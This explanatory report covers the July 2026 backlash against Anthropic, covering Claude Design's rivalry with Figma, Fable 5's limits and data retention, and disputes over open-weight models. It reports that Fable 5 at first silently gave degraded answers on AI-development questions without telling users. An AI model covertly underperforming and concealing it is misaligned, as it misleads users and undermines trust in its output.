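# The Silicon Valley backlash against Anthropic reported by the Wall Street Journal in July 2026

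## What the Wall Street Journal reported

In late July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a growing backlash in Silicon Valley against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Startup founders, software executives and AI researchers had come to distrust the company, and some said they were turning to cheaper models. They objected to Anthropic products that competed with those of its own partners, to hidden limits in its new model Fable 5, to its policy of storing customers' data for 30 days, and to its executives' warnings about AI models that anyone can download. Critics saw those warnings as an attempt to hold back competitors. Anthropic replied that its restrictions were meant to keep powerful models from causing serious harm. The backlash came at an awkward time for the company, which had begun the process of going public in June. Digital Journal's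 *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported that it went public on November 19, while about a hundred people protested outside its offices against the race to build ever more powerful AI.

### Anthropic in July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over disagreements about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, the usual name for the few firms that train the most capable models.

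Anthropic sells Claude to individuals by subscription, at $20 a month for the basic plan and $100 to $200 for the larger ones, according to the investment site inter.capital. Its bigger business is the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, so a startup that builds a product on Claude pays Anthropic a little each time someone uses that product. The people who complained to the Journal came from the business side of the market, which provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in early June, according to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026). PitchBook also reported that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year.

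On May 28 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. It put its run-rate revenue, recent sales projected over a full year, above $47 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that the valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time. Four days after the funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a US company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Bloomberg reported that the company could go public as soon as the fall.

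Run-rate figures make a fast-growing company look larger, but Anthropic's booked sales also rose sharply. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the $1.16 billion booked in the same months of 2025. The figures come from the public version of the filing, which followed in October. A supplier growing at that rate can lose a fair number of annoyed customers without the loss being visible in its total sales.

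Claude is a closed model, so customers can use it only as a service, and Anthropic sets the price, limits and terms. The alternative the Journal's sources had in mind was an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *Our position on open-weights models* that such models cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. A business that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to worry about a supplier raising the price, withdrawing the model or storing its data. That independence also raises safety concerns, because the developer can't take a model back once it has published the weights. Chinese companies dominated the category in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and their best models had come close to the best American ones.

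### The claims, and who made them

The Journal had published *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* by the night of July 28, New York time. Within hours, the technology desk of the Chinese portal iFeng published the most detailed retelling, *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which goes through the article point by point. Shorter accounts followed on the Russian security site SecurityLab, in *Партнер сегодня — конкурент завтра. Кремниевая долина решила прекратить фокусы Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), and on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀* (卜). The retellings agree on the main speakers and the substance of what they said.

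The Journal's article began with founders, executives and researchers who said they had started turning to cheaper models after watching Anthropic release tools that competed with other companies' products. The main example was Claude Design, launched in April, which some in the industry saw as aimed directly at Figma, a design-software company and Anthropic partner. Soon afterwards, Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, told an audience that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid in their communications", as quoted in *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026) from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Sarah Sachs, the head of AI at the note-taking company Notion, who was at the event, said the industry had learned a lot from the episode and that some companies might have trusted Anthropic too much.

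Critics also objected to Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models. Vishal Misra, vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University's engineering school, praised the company's products but said its statements about safety and risk did not stand up to scrutiny. In his view, Anthropic frightens the public about these models, and the fear helps it obtain rules that suit it. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Other critics, including some government officials, said Anthropic has a commercial reason to talk down cheap open models, because they threaten its revenue when it is about to list its shares.

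Amodei had answered part of this on July 27, the day before the article appeared, in a post that the Journal quoted. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

The Journal also quoted one outside defender of Anthropic, Kevin Bryan, an associate professor at the University of Toronto who studies innovation. Bryan said that worries about releasing the most capable models openly are real and widely shared. He said users immediately strip the safeguards (the measures that block or weaken certain requests) from any open model, and nobody can do anything about it after release. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, since a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Bryan and Misra disagree about whether the warnings are sound, but the article quoted both too briefly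 for either to show it.

Mark Suman, co-founder and chief executive of Maple, a startup that makes AI productivity tools, accused Anthropic of a double standard. Anthropic objects to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually to copy its abilities at lower cost. Suman said Anthropic had itself distilled the entire internet without paying royalties. He used the term loosely, since learning from web pages is different from learning from a rival model's answers, but his complaint about payment does not depend on that distinction.

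The Journal also described Anthropic's isolation. More than 70 firms had signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google had joined them, but Anthropic had not. Technologists and policymakers also worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would become a duopoly. That was the main concern at a street protest in San Francisco on July 25. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, had helped organise the protest. Mahesh Lambe, an AI researcher who took part, accused the frontier labs of hoarding intelligence.

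Late in the article, the Journal returned to the startups. Founders and executives, whom none of the retellings names, said Claude Design had been a wake-up call. Some had concluded that Anthropic might build a competing tool and take their customers, and had then seriously considered cheaper open-weight models, especially those from outside the American frontier labs. Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model with added safety limits, made matters worse in June. At first it gave degraded answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Companies that handle sensitive data were also unhappy that Fable 5 came without zero data retention, under which a provider stores nothing from the requests it answers. Some feared that Anthropic would train new models on their data and use those models to compete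 with them.

Anthropic's spokesperson defended the measures as necessary for keeping the models safe. The spokesperson said the limits on answers were meant to stop foreign adversaries from using the models in ways that create serious security risks. The spokesperson also said that employees could not view the stored conversations, that Anthropic had committed not to train new models on them, and that the storage rule covered only Fable and Mythos. None of the retellings includes a reply from Anthropic about Claude Design, the complaint the Journal put first.

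### What kind of evidence this was

The article relied on interviews and a few public events that anyone could check. Its named speakers are good evidence of bad feeling. Sachs, for example, is an executive at a well-known software company and had little to gain by saying publicly that people trusted a leading AI supplier too much. Axios also reported that week that Anthropic had strained its relationships with developers, policymakers and partners.

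The evidence that customers were leaving is much weaker. In the account by 凤凰网科技, none of the named speakers says their own company dropped Claude or cut its spending. Field complained about candour and Suman about hypocrisy. Sachs spoke of lessons learned, Misra and Bryan are academics, and Lambe was at a demonstration. The claim that companies were switching comes from the unnamed founders and executives. They may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, particularly if they were still buying from Anthropic. But readers can't tell how many there were, or whether they moved their main product to another model or just a few cheap background jobs.

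The retellings disagree on how far the switching had gone. Shopifreaks says customers had already "moved budgets", while Antipov's Russian version says some young companies had begun to consider the cheaper models. 凤凰网科技 falls between the two, saying founders had started to turn to them. These situations would affect Anthropic's revenue very differently, but readers can't tell which is right because the article, as retold, doesn't give the number of departing customers, the money involved or an estimate of the effect on sales. It also doesn't compare Anthropic's customers with OpenAI's or Google's. If startups everywhere were trying out cheap Chinese models that summer, some of Anthropic's customers would have done so whatever they thought of the company.

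The few available figures were evidence to the contrary, though they came too early to settle much. Business customers kept paying premium prices despite the complaints, Axios reported in the same piece, and Claude still ranked at or near the top of most independent tests. The $47 billion run rate dates from May, before Fable 5 existed, and the first-half sales figures run only through June, weeks after its release.

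The Journal got Field's remark from people who had been at the event. 凤凰网科技 keeps that attribution, but Antipov and 卜 drop it and present the remark as a public statement. 卜 also added a post from Reddit's ClaudeAI forum, which did not come from the Journal, showing what looked like one company's notice to its staff. According to the notice, the US government had told the company to stop using every Anthropic product, and employees had until August 31 to comply. An anonymous forum post is weak evidence of such an order, and even weaker evidence for the Wallstreetcn headline, which announced a forced ban on Claude products. Even if the notice is real, it has little to do with founders choosing cheap open-weight models, since under it engineers were to move to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which runs on closed models.

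### From April to the end of July

Axios had reported customer complaints before the Journal did. In the spring it described two months of trouble over quality, pricing, security and capacity, with some developers accusing Anthropic of quietly downgrading its flagship model, Opus 4.6. By late July, the policy fight over open-weight models had added to these commercial complaints. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) followed the open letter as it gained signatures over a weekend, and the trade site PPC Land counted 77 firms on it by July 28.

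- April: Anthropic launches Claude Design; Field criticises the company at an event soon afterwards.
- May 28: Anthropic announces the $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation.
- June 1: Anthropic submits its confidential draft S-1.
- June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 with hidden limits and 30-day data retention, then apologises for hiding the limits.
- June 12 to July 1: US export controls keep Fable and Mythos offline, for "nearly three weeks" in Axios' count.
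- July 20: Axios reports that some US officials are considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.
- July 24: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies publish the open letter; OpenAI and Google join by the end of the weekend.
- July 25: Supporters of open-weight models demonstrate in downtown San Francisco.
- July 27: Amodei publishes his post on open-weight models.
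- July 28: Anthropic joins more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.
- July 28: The Journal's article is out by the end of the day in New York.

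## Three explanations of the backlash

The Journal's sources agreed that Anthropic had lost trust but disagreed about why it had behaved as it did. Three explanations recur in the commentary. The commercial explanation is that Anthropic uses the language of safety to get what it wants as a business. The precautionary explanation is that the disputed measures follow from its leaders' long-held beliefs about dangerous models, and that unpopularity is a consequence of acting on those beliefs. The supplier explanation, which gives little weight to safety or hypocrisy, is that any company selling a key input will eventually move into its customers' markets, and that the customers should have planned for it.

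### Safety as a business argument

In the commercial explanation, critics infer that commercial advantage decides which precautions Anthropic adopts, and that safety is the reason it gives in public. They base this on several coincidences, since one alone would mean little: the limits in Fable 5 hampered people building rival models, the storage rule kept customers' requests on Anthropic's machines, and the warnings about open-weight models concerned the cheapest substitute for Claude.

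Part of this charge predates the Journal's report by nine months. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Amodei was still answering the accusation in August 2026, when he called the argument between people who fear regulatory capture and people who want AI spread widely through open models a false choice, according to Fortune (2026).

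A broader version appeared in the business newsletter Stratechery six weeks before the Journal's article. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) started from the labs' finances. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that other developers, mostly Chinese, then distil and turn into cheap commodities. A lab that only sells access to a model may never recover its costs. Thompson expects the lasting profit to go to whoever deals directly with users, so Anthropic has to offer products for particular kinds of work, and people's use of those products yields data that improves the next one. He predicted that the company would do this while restricting the API, and give safety as the reason. He could even imagine Anthropic one day having to train on its stored data for the sake of safety, which the company has committed not to do.

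Yet Thompson doesn't think Anthropic is lying. In his account, its people really believe they alone take superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) seriously enough, and this belief excuses one decision after another. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that each decision also suits the business. He compares Anthropic most closely to Apple, which presents self-serving choices as good for users and is often right.

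The commercial explanation has two versions, and evidence against one may not count against the other. In the cynical version, executives exaggerate dangers they don't believe in. In Thompson's version, they believe in the dangers, but their interests still influence which precautions seem necessary. Claude Design fits neither version well because it is a product rather than a precaution.

### Precaution and its price

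Anthropic's defenders start from its leaders' beliefs. Before he had any AI to sell, Amodei thought it might end in catastrophe. If he is right, the maker of a very capable model has to look for misuse, which is hard without records. It also has to avoid speeding up developers who take fewer precautions, and it has reason to fear a release that nobody can withdraw. Customers who want privacy, researchers who want full answers and businesses that depend on open models will resent these measures. On this view, their anger is to be expected if the company does what it always said it would, so it isn't evidence of bad faith.

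*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers the best support for the starting premise. Alexander points to a 62-page strategy debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence. Amodei did not work in tech then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he talked about an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. Alexander also argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

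This nearly refutes the cynical version of the commercial explanation. It doesn't count against Thompson's version, since a person can sincerely fear AI from 2013 onwards and still find, in 2026, that the precautions they think of are the profitable ones. Alexander was also defending the warnings about extinction, and a general fear of superintelligence doesn't settle whether Anthropic needs to keep a bank's requests on its servers for 30 days.

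Justifying Claude Design on safety grounds takes a further premise, and Anthropic has one. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company is pursuing "a race to the top on safety," in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and AI companies come to compete on safety. Amodei wrote in October that this strategy is far more effective when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. Staying there is expensive, so a product that brings in revenue becomes part of the safety plan. Even CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous and severe critic of the plan, granted in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

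The premise that revenue is a means to safety may be true, but it makes the precautionary explanation very hard to refute, because almost any profitable decision is then consistent with that explanation.

Some people who share Amodei's fears reject the explanation. Nate Soares argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), posted the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company does not behave sensibly by its leaders' own worldview. Soares wrote that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others would do it worse takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. If Anthropic has neglected that duty, its leaders' beliefs explain less of its conduct than its defenders suppose. The startup founders had the opposite complaint, since they mostly wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic.

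### What any supplier would do

In emails to the trade press about the backlash, several software executives treated Anthropic as a typical case. They argued, roughly, that a company selling access to a model can earn more by selling the finished product. Its rivals are under the same pressure, so switching to a friendlier lab would not solve the problem. Their remedy is to build software so that one model can replace another. Economists have studied suppliers of this kind in other industries, and the argument does not depend on what Amodei believes.

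Ashish Nagar, chief executive of LevelAI, put this explanation most directly. He said the industry was realising that model providers are competitors, not utilities, and that every company needs to make its models replaceable. LevelAI sells AI software for customer-service centres, a market that a frontier lab could easily enter. Gary Barlet, the public-sector technology chief at the security company Illumio, wondered why anyone was surprised, since Anthropic isn't a nonprofit and operates in an extremely competitive and expensive market. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but it still has to make money. Barlet had less at stake than Nagar because Illumio's product limits how far an intruder can spread through a network.

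Two others gave variants of this explanation. Matt Darrow, who runs Vivun, a company that sells AI software for sales teams, objected that Anthropic presents itself as a neutral foundation and then competes with the companies built on it, without understanding how people in their markets work. In sales, Darrow said, most people want technology already tailored to their business and don't want to become AI builders. This may be accurate, but it also roughly matches Vivun's own sales pitch. Lawrence Snapp, chief executive of TrustScale, said AI companies in general can't ask the market to trust their intentions while ignoring their conflicts of interest, and called for independent verification.

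Darrow and Snapp had moved partly away from the supplier explanation. If Anthropic's offence was posing as neutral or asking for trust, a supplier that was open about its commercial aims could have launched the same products without doing either.

*Claude was the nice guy of AI*, Liu's column from the spring, shows the same mixture. Liu's startup makes AI agents that reproduce the work of professionals. It moved partly away from Claude after customers complained of slow and inconsistent results, and it now designs its systems so that it can switch providers at any time. That decision was about service quality and did not depend on any view of Anthropic's motives. But Liu also reports that a bank's technology chief and an executive at one of Anthropic's investors complained of hypocrisy. A friend who could have worked at either Anthropic or OpenAI chose OpenAI because there, at least, "you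 know where they stand".

The supplier explanation accounts well for customers who spread their risk across suppliers, but less well for those who feel more betrayed by Anthropic than by OpenAI. OpenAI also sells products directly to users and, according to Thompson, collects data from their work through Codex much as Anthropic does through Claude.

### Why the measures alone cannot settle it

A single measure, such as the limits in Fable 5, reveals little about motive, because business and safety aims could both lead to it. In a June newsletter that Reece (2026) quoted, Thompson wrote that he saw "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision" to cut off competitors, while Anthropic's employees and advocates saw "a regrettable but understandable safety decision".

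Anthropic's adoption of such limits is evidence about its motives only if one motive would have made adoption more likely than the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that cared only about safety would have a 60% chance of adopting them, and that a company that cared only about sales would have the same chance. The news that Anthropic adopted them would then not change the odds between the two motives. If the sales-minded company had only a 20% chance, the same news would triple the odds in favour of safety. For a measure that serves both ends, the two chances are close to equal, so adopting it is weak evidence for either motive over the other. A company can also have both motives, in which case the useful evidence is what it does when they conflict.

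Critics can reply that they have a series of measures that were all good for Anthropic's business. That would be telling if the measures were a random sample of what Anthropic does, but critics cite the decisions that hurt them, just as Anthropic cites the ones that hurt its own interests.

Both kinds of list appeared in October, when Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had asked what sort of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had listed $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. He also listed a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei listed Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI safety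 law, its strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos, a clash with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei called some of Calvin's items ordinary business, conceded that the company could have handled others better, and defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

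Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks its dangers are severe, agreed that the items on Amodei's list had come at substantial cost. He wrote that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each, but he did not think any were "nefarious schemes". He added that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act, partly in ways the public could not see. He has criticised the company's judgement much more harshly. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, published a week earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) called the draft bill a very bad sign because Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would reject even on better terms.

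His verdict is more credible than praise from people with a financial stake in Anthropic, such as Reid Hoffman. Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys" when Sacks attacked it in 2025, but Fortune noted that he is a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic.

### Four tests of motive

The useful cases are those where the safer choice differs from the more profitable one, or where Anthropic could have gotten the same protection another way.

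A company that cared only about sales would not give up revenue for long, so sacrifices are the usual evidence that a company cares about something else. Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell to companies based in China. Axios reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a fight over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But a sacrifice is good evidence only if the company foresaw it and could have avoided it, which is why Mowshowitz's remark about forced hands matters. The company should also lose more than it gains. Axios concluded that the caution and stubbornness that isolated Anthropic had also helped it take the lead, and Thompson thinks its sense of mission attracts researchers, many of them from OpenAI. A sacrifice is weaker evidence if better recruitment makes up for it. The delay of Mythos also lasted only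 about two months for the general public, who then got Fable 5.

Another test is whether Anthropic accepts for itself the rule it proposes for others. Amodei says it does on open-weight models. In Anthropic's July post, he asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also opposed banning American companies from using open-weight models, while admitting that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition. The same rule can still affect open and closed developers differently, because the owner of a closed model can monitor its users after release and the developer of an open one mostly can't.

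Distillation is a more awkward case. Critics cited by Axios thought Anthropic was poorly placed to object to it after settling a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The Fable 5 limits raise the same difficulty. Anthropic justified them in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, by citing the risk of accelerating AI development as a whole. Yet Calvin's list includes the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Anthropic's answer, in the passage of the system card that Thompson quotes, is that other developers may lack safeguards to match its own. That may well be true, but Anthropic is deciding for itself whether it should be exempt.

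A lawyer would ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. For the Fable 5 limits, Anthropic had adopted a possible alternative by June 15: the model now passes such requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. If this protects about as well, the original secrecy burdened users needlessly. If secrecy kept determined rivals from working around the limits, Anthropic gave up some safety by dropping it. For the storage rule, the question is whether searching for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, requires a full 30 days of records, and whether Anthropic has to hold them itself.

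Disclosure is easier to check. Anthropic described the Fable 5 limits in the system card at launch and wrote there that users would not see them at work. This is some evidence of good faith, since a company trying to cripple its rivals secretly would be unlikely to publish the plan. Thompson nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had shown it was both able and willing to alter its models silently in pursuit of its policies. The notice was also little help to users, who could not see when the limits were affecting them.

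### The facts in dispute

These tests bear on motive, about which the supplier explanation makes no claim. That explanation stands or falls on a comparison with OpenAI and Google. The rest of the quarrel also turns on facts that somebody could in principle establish:

- What Anthropic told Figma about Claude Design, and when. A supplier may enter a customer's market with or without warning.
- Whether Anthropic gives its own products better prices or access than it gives the companies that build on Claude, and whether other labs do the same. If Anthropic alone does so, the supplier explanation fails.
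- Whom the Fable 5 limits affected. A precaution against reckless frontier developers should have left ordinary researchers and small startups mostly alone.
- Whether the stored requests exposed misuse that a shorter period would have missed, and whether any of them reached the people who train models or plan products.
- Whether capable open-weight models add dangers that closed ones don't, and what the rules Anthropic asked for would have done to the businesses that release them.
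- Where departing customers went. Those who moved to OpenAI had a grievance with Anthropic in particular, or found a better product. Those who moved to open-weight models may simply have wanted lower prices or independence from every lab, and those who kept Claude and added a second supplier did what Nagar recommends.

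## Claude Design and the quarrel with Figma

Many companies use Figma's software to design the screens of their websites and apps before programmers build them. Figma's quarrel with Anthropic is the easiest of the Journal's examples to check, because Figma is a listed company that has to disclose a director's departure and publish its sales every quarter. The dates are mostly certain, and there are figures for judging the damage. It is much less clear what Anthropic told Figma before the launch, which was the subject of Field's complaint.

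### Partners until April

Before Claude Design, Figma was a customer and partner of Anthropic. Figma Make, a tool that turns a written prompt or an existing design into a working prototype or web app, used Claude models. On February 17 Figma announced Code to Canvas, which converts interfaces made in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into designs that people can edit in Figma. By then programmers could produce finished-looking screens by prompting an AI tool, without opening Figma, and the new feature gave them a reason to bring that work into Figma.

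Shareholders were already concerned about Figma working with Anthropic, and Field was asked about this when the company reported its results the next day, according to Fortune (2026). Figma continued to mention the partnership in its filings after the quarrel had begun. Its *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026), which shareholders received from about April 22, lists Claude Code, ChatGPT, Cursor and Gemini among the tools with which Figma deepened its integrations in 2025.

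### From the resignation to the remark

On Tuesday, April 14, Mike Krieger of Anthropic, a co-founder of Instagram, resigned from Figma's board. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma’s board*, The Information reported the same day that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, would include design tools that could compete with Figma's main product. Anthropic launched Claude Design that Friday, April 17. The following Monday, at a private AI event, Andrew Reed, a Sequoia Capital partner who sits on Figma's board, asked Field to talk about his relationship with Anthropic.

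Konrad (2026) confirmed Field's answer with two people who were in the room and published it on April 23 in *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud*. Field called Krieger "a great guy" who had been awesome on the board, then made the "not consistently candid" remark about Anthropic that the Journal later repeated.

OpenAI's board had used almost the same words in November 2023 when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and an audience of AI people would have recognised them. Field may have been partly joking, but he was still accusing Anthropic of holding something back, though he did not say what in the words Konrad quoted.

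### Krieger's two roles

Accounts of the resignation disagree about Krieger's job. TechCrunch called him Anthropic's chief product officer, a post he had left three months earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* announced in January that Krieger was joining Labs, the company's team for experimental products, and that Ami Vora would lead the Product organisation. The Verge's Hayden Field (2026), in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*, reported that his new title was "member of technical staff". He would lead Labs with Ben Mann and report to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Webex's *Enterprise & AI*, a page introducing him as a speaker, lists both his old job and his new one.

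The correct title makes the conflict of interest sharper, because Krieger was jointly running the team that developed Claude Design while he was a director of Figma. After his move, Figma also put him on its board's compensation committee, which he joined in February. Figma fills that committee with directors it considers independent, so its board evidently did not regard his new job as disqualifying. The committee deals with executives' pay and has no say over product plans, but Krieger also sat on the full board, which met nine times in 2025.

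Figma wrote in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a mandatory filing with the US securities regulator, that Krieger had resigned with immediate effect and that his decision "was not due to any disagreement with Figma" over its operations, policies or practices. Companies use this wording to tell shareholders that a director is not leaving in protest. It doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because a director on good terms with management may still have to leave when his own team is about to release a rival product. Figma gave no other reason.

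None of this shows that Krieger passed Figma's plans to Anthropic, and Field's praise for him is some evidence that he didn't. It would help to know when Labs decided to release the product, and whether Krieger stayed out of Figma's product strategy discussions after that.

### What Claude Design does

Claude Design produces visual work from written instructions. Anthropic said in its launch post that Claude first reads a team's code and design files to build a design system, the standard set of colours, typefaces and components (such as buttons and menus) that keeps a company's products looking alike. Every later project uses that system automatically.

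The user then describes what they want. They can also upload images or documents, or capture parts of the company's live website so that the result resembles the real product. Claude makes a first version, and the user changes it by chatting, commenting on a particular element or editing the text directly. Claude also makes sliders to suit the design, for adjusting things like spacing and colour. Colleagues with editing rights can talk to Claude in the same conversation.

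Users can export finished work as a PDF, a PowerPoint file or a web page, or send it to the design service Canva. If the design is meant to become software, Claude bundles it for the user to pass to Claude Code with a single instruction.

Claude Design produces its designs as web pages. Nate Parrott, the Anthropic designer who built the original version, first tried giving Claude screenshots and asking it to design a feature, but the results were poor. In *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it to explore*, Parrott (2026) explained that the breakthrough was to ask for HTML, the language of web pages, which Claude writes well and which can hold almost anything a slide deck or PDF can. An HTML prototype can also respond to clicks from the start, whereas in a traditional design tool, Parrott noted, the designer has to draw every state of every screen and then link them by hand.

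Claude Design launched as a research preview, an early release for testing. Paying Claude subscribers got it as part of their plans, within their usual limits. For Enterprise customers it was off until an administrator enabled it, so the large companies that matter most to Figma did not all get it at once. By late July Anthropic was calling it a beta, and users could move prototypes back and forth between Claude Design and Claude Code. They could also connect GitHub, where many companies keep their code, and have Claude fetch their existing screens and components as a starting point.

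### How much of this is Figma's business

Claude Design overlaps most with Figma Make, since both turn a prompt or an existing design into a working prototype and apply the company's design system to it. Rocket Mortgage, for example, built its design system into Figma Make as a template for the whole organisation, whereas Claude Design would try to derive the equivalent from the company's code.

Claude Design overlaps less with Figma's main product, a shared canvas where several people can adjust every element of a design by hand at the same time. Claude Design also allows direct editing, but Parrott recommends using that feature for final touches. Parrott also wrote that the tool is a poor fit for logos because it has no image model, and recommended Claude Code for building production software. Much of what Claude Design makes, such as pitch decks and one-page summaries, competes more obviously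 with PowerPoint than with Figma.

Konrad reported that Anthropic had not expected a spat, and the company's descriptions of the product suggest one possible reason. In the launch post, Anthropic singled out founders, product managers and marketers who have an idea but no background in design. Parrott placed the tool "one click above product design", for visuals whose main job is to communicate or try out ideas. Anyone at Anthropic who saw it this way could reasonably have expected it to replace a lot of bad slides without drawing designers away from Figma.

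But Anthropic was also courting designers. The first use it listed was designers turning static mockups into interactive prototypes, and by Parrott's account its own product designers had immediately started using the internal version for that. The team stopped describing it as a tool for product mockups only after colleagues had begun using it for other work. Saying the product was for non-designers also didn't separate it from Figma, whose proxy statement put non-designers at roughly two-thirds of its monthly active users at the end of 2025. Designers probably spend far more time in the software, but Figma was already serving the product managers Anthropic had in mind.

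By August, Field was describing the difference between the products much as Anthropic did. On the August 5 earnings call (Figma, 2026), he answered a question about rival tools, including one the transcript calls "cloud design", evidently Claude Design. He said some of these tools suited individuals or small teams, while Figma was built for professional designers making software at scale, which was different from producing "bathroom signs or greeting cards". He was talking to investors and had an incentive to play down a rival.

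Figma was meanwhile moving towards Anthropic's business. In May it began letting teams work directly on their production code in Figma Make, and in June it announced Code Layers, which puts working code on the Figma canvas. Field told investors that teams could now get from an idea to a shipped product without leaving Figma. Anthropic sells Claude Code for a large part of that work. In February the two companies had divided the work fairly naturally, with Anthropic handling code and Figma handling design, but by the summer each was trying to do both.

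### Whether Anthropic owed Figma a warning

Parrott's account gives some idea of how long Anthropic could have known. Claude Design grew out of a side project that Parrott began in the autumn of 2025. It became a small internal prototype, and Labs was persuaded to staff it after everyone at a team offsite used it to make slides for their pitches. Parrott did not date the offsite. If Labs staffed the project before February 17, Anthropic was working on a competing product when Figma announced a feature built around Claude Code. If Labs staffed it in March, the people who dealt with Figma in February may have had nothing to disclose.

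Still, there is a decent case for not telling Figma in advance. Companies seldom tell a customer about an unreleased product that will compete with it, because the customer would use the time to prepare a response. Figma is also publicly traded, so advance word of the launch could have been market-sensitive. Krieger left Figma's board before the product came out, as he should have.

"Not consistently candid" would cover both silence and false reassurance, though. Field has a serious grievance if Figma asked whether Anthropic was building a design tool and got a misleading answer, but a much weaker one if Figma never asked or Anthropic declined to discuss its plans.

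Like Anthropic, Google supplies Figma with AI models and competes with it through its own design tool, Stitch. Yet Field spoke only warmly of Google on the earnings call of May 14, four weeks after the launch of Claude Design. He said he was "very, very thankful" for the partnership and could see no substantial effect from Stitch (Figma, 2026). He said of Anthropic that "we can't dismiss them", because it could train its own models and combine them with its own products, which Google can also do.

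So Field does not seem to resent every supplier that competes with Figma, which is weak evidence against the view that Anthropic only did what any supplier would. The difference may be due to Anthropic's conduct, to Google being a big Figma customer, or to Stitch not having worried anybody. On the same call, Field said Figma talked to its partners wherever possible to try to find out which new tools would be direct competitors. If he expected to learn about Claude Design that way, his irritation in April is understandable.

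### What happened to Figma's sales

Claude Design came out 17 days into the second quarter, so any early loss of customers should show up in the figures for April to June. The table starts two quarters earlier, with results from Figma's February *Prepared Remarks* (2026). Williams's *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS* (2026) gives the third-quarter revenue, and EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026) gives its growth rate.

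| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Net dollar retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $304 million | 40% | 136% |
| January–March 2026 | $333 million | 46% | 139% |
| April–June 2026 | $370 million | 48% | 136% |
| July–September 2026 | $391 million | 43% | – |

Net dollar retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier. Figma calculates it for customers paying more than $10,000 a year. A rate of 136% means the group's total spending rose 36%, even after counting customers who left.

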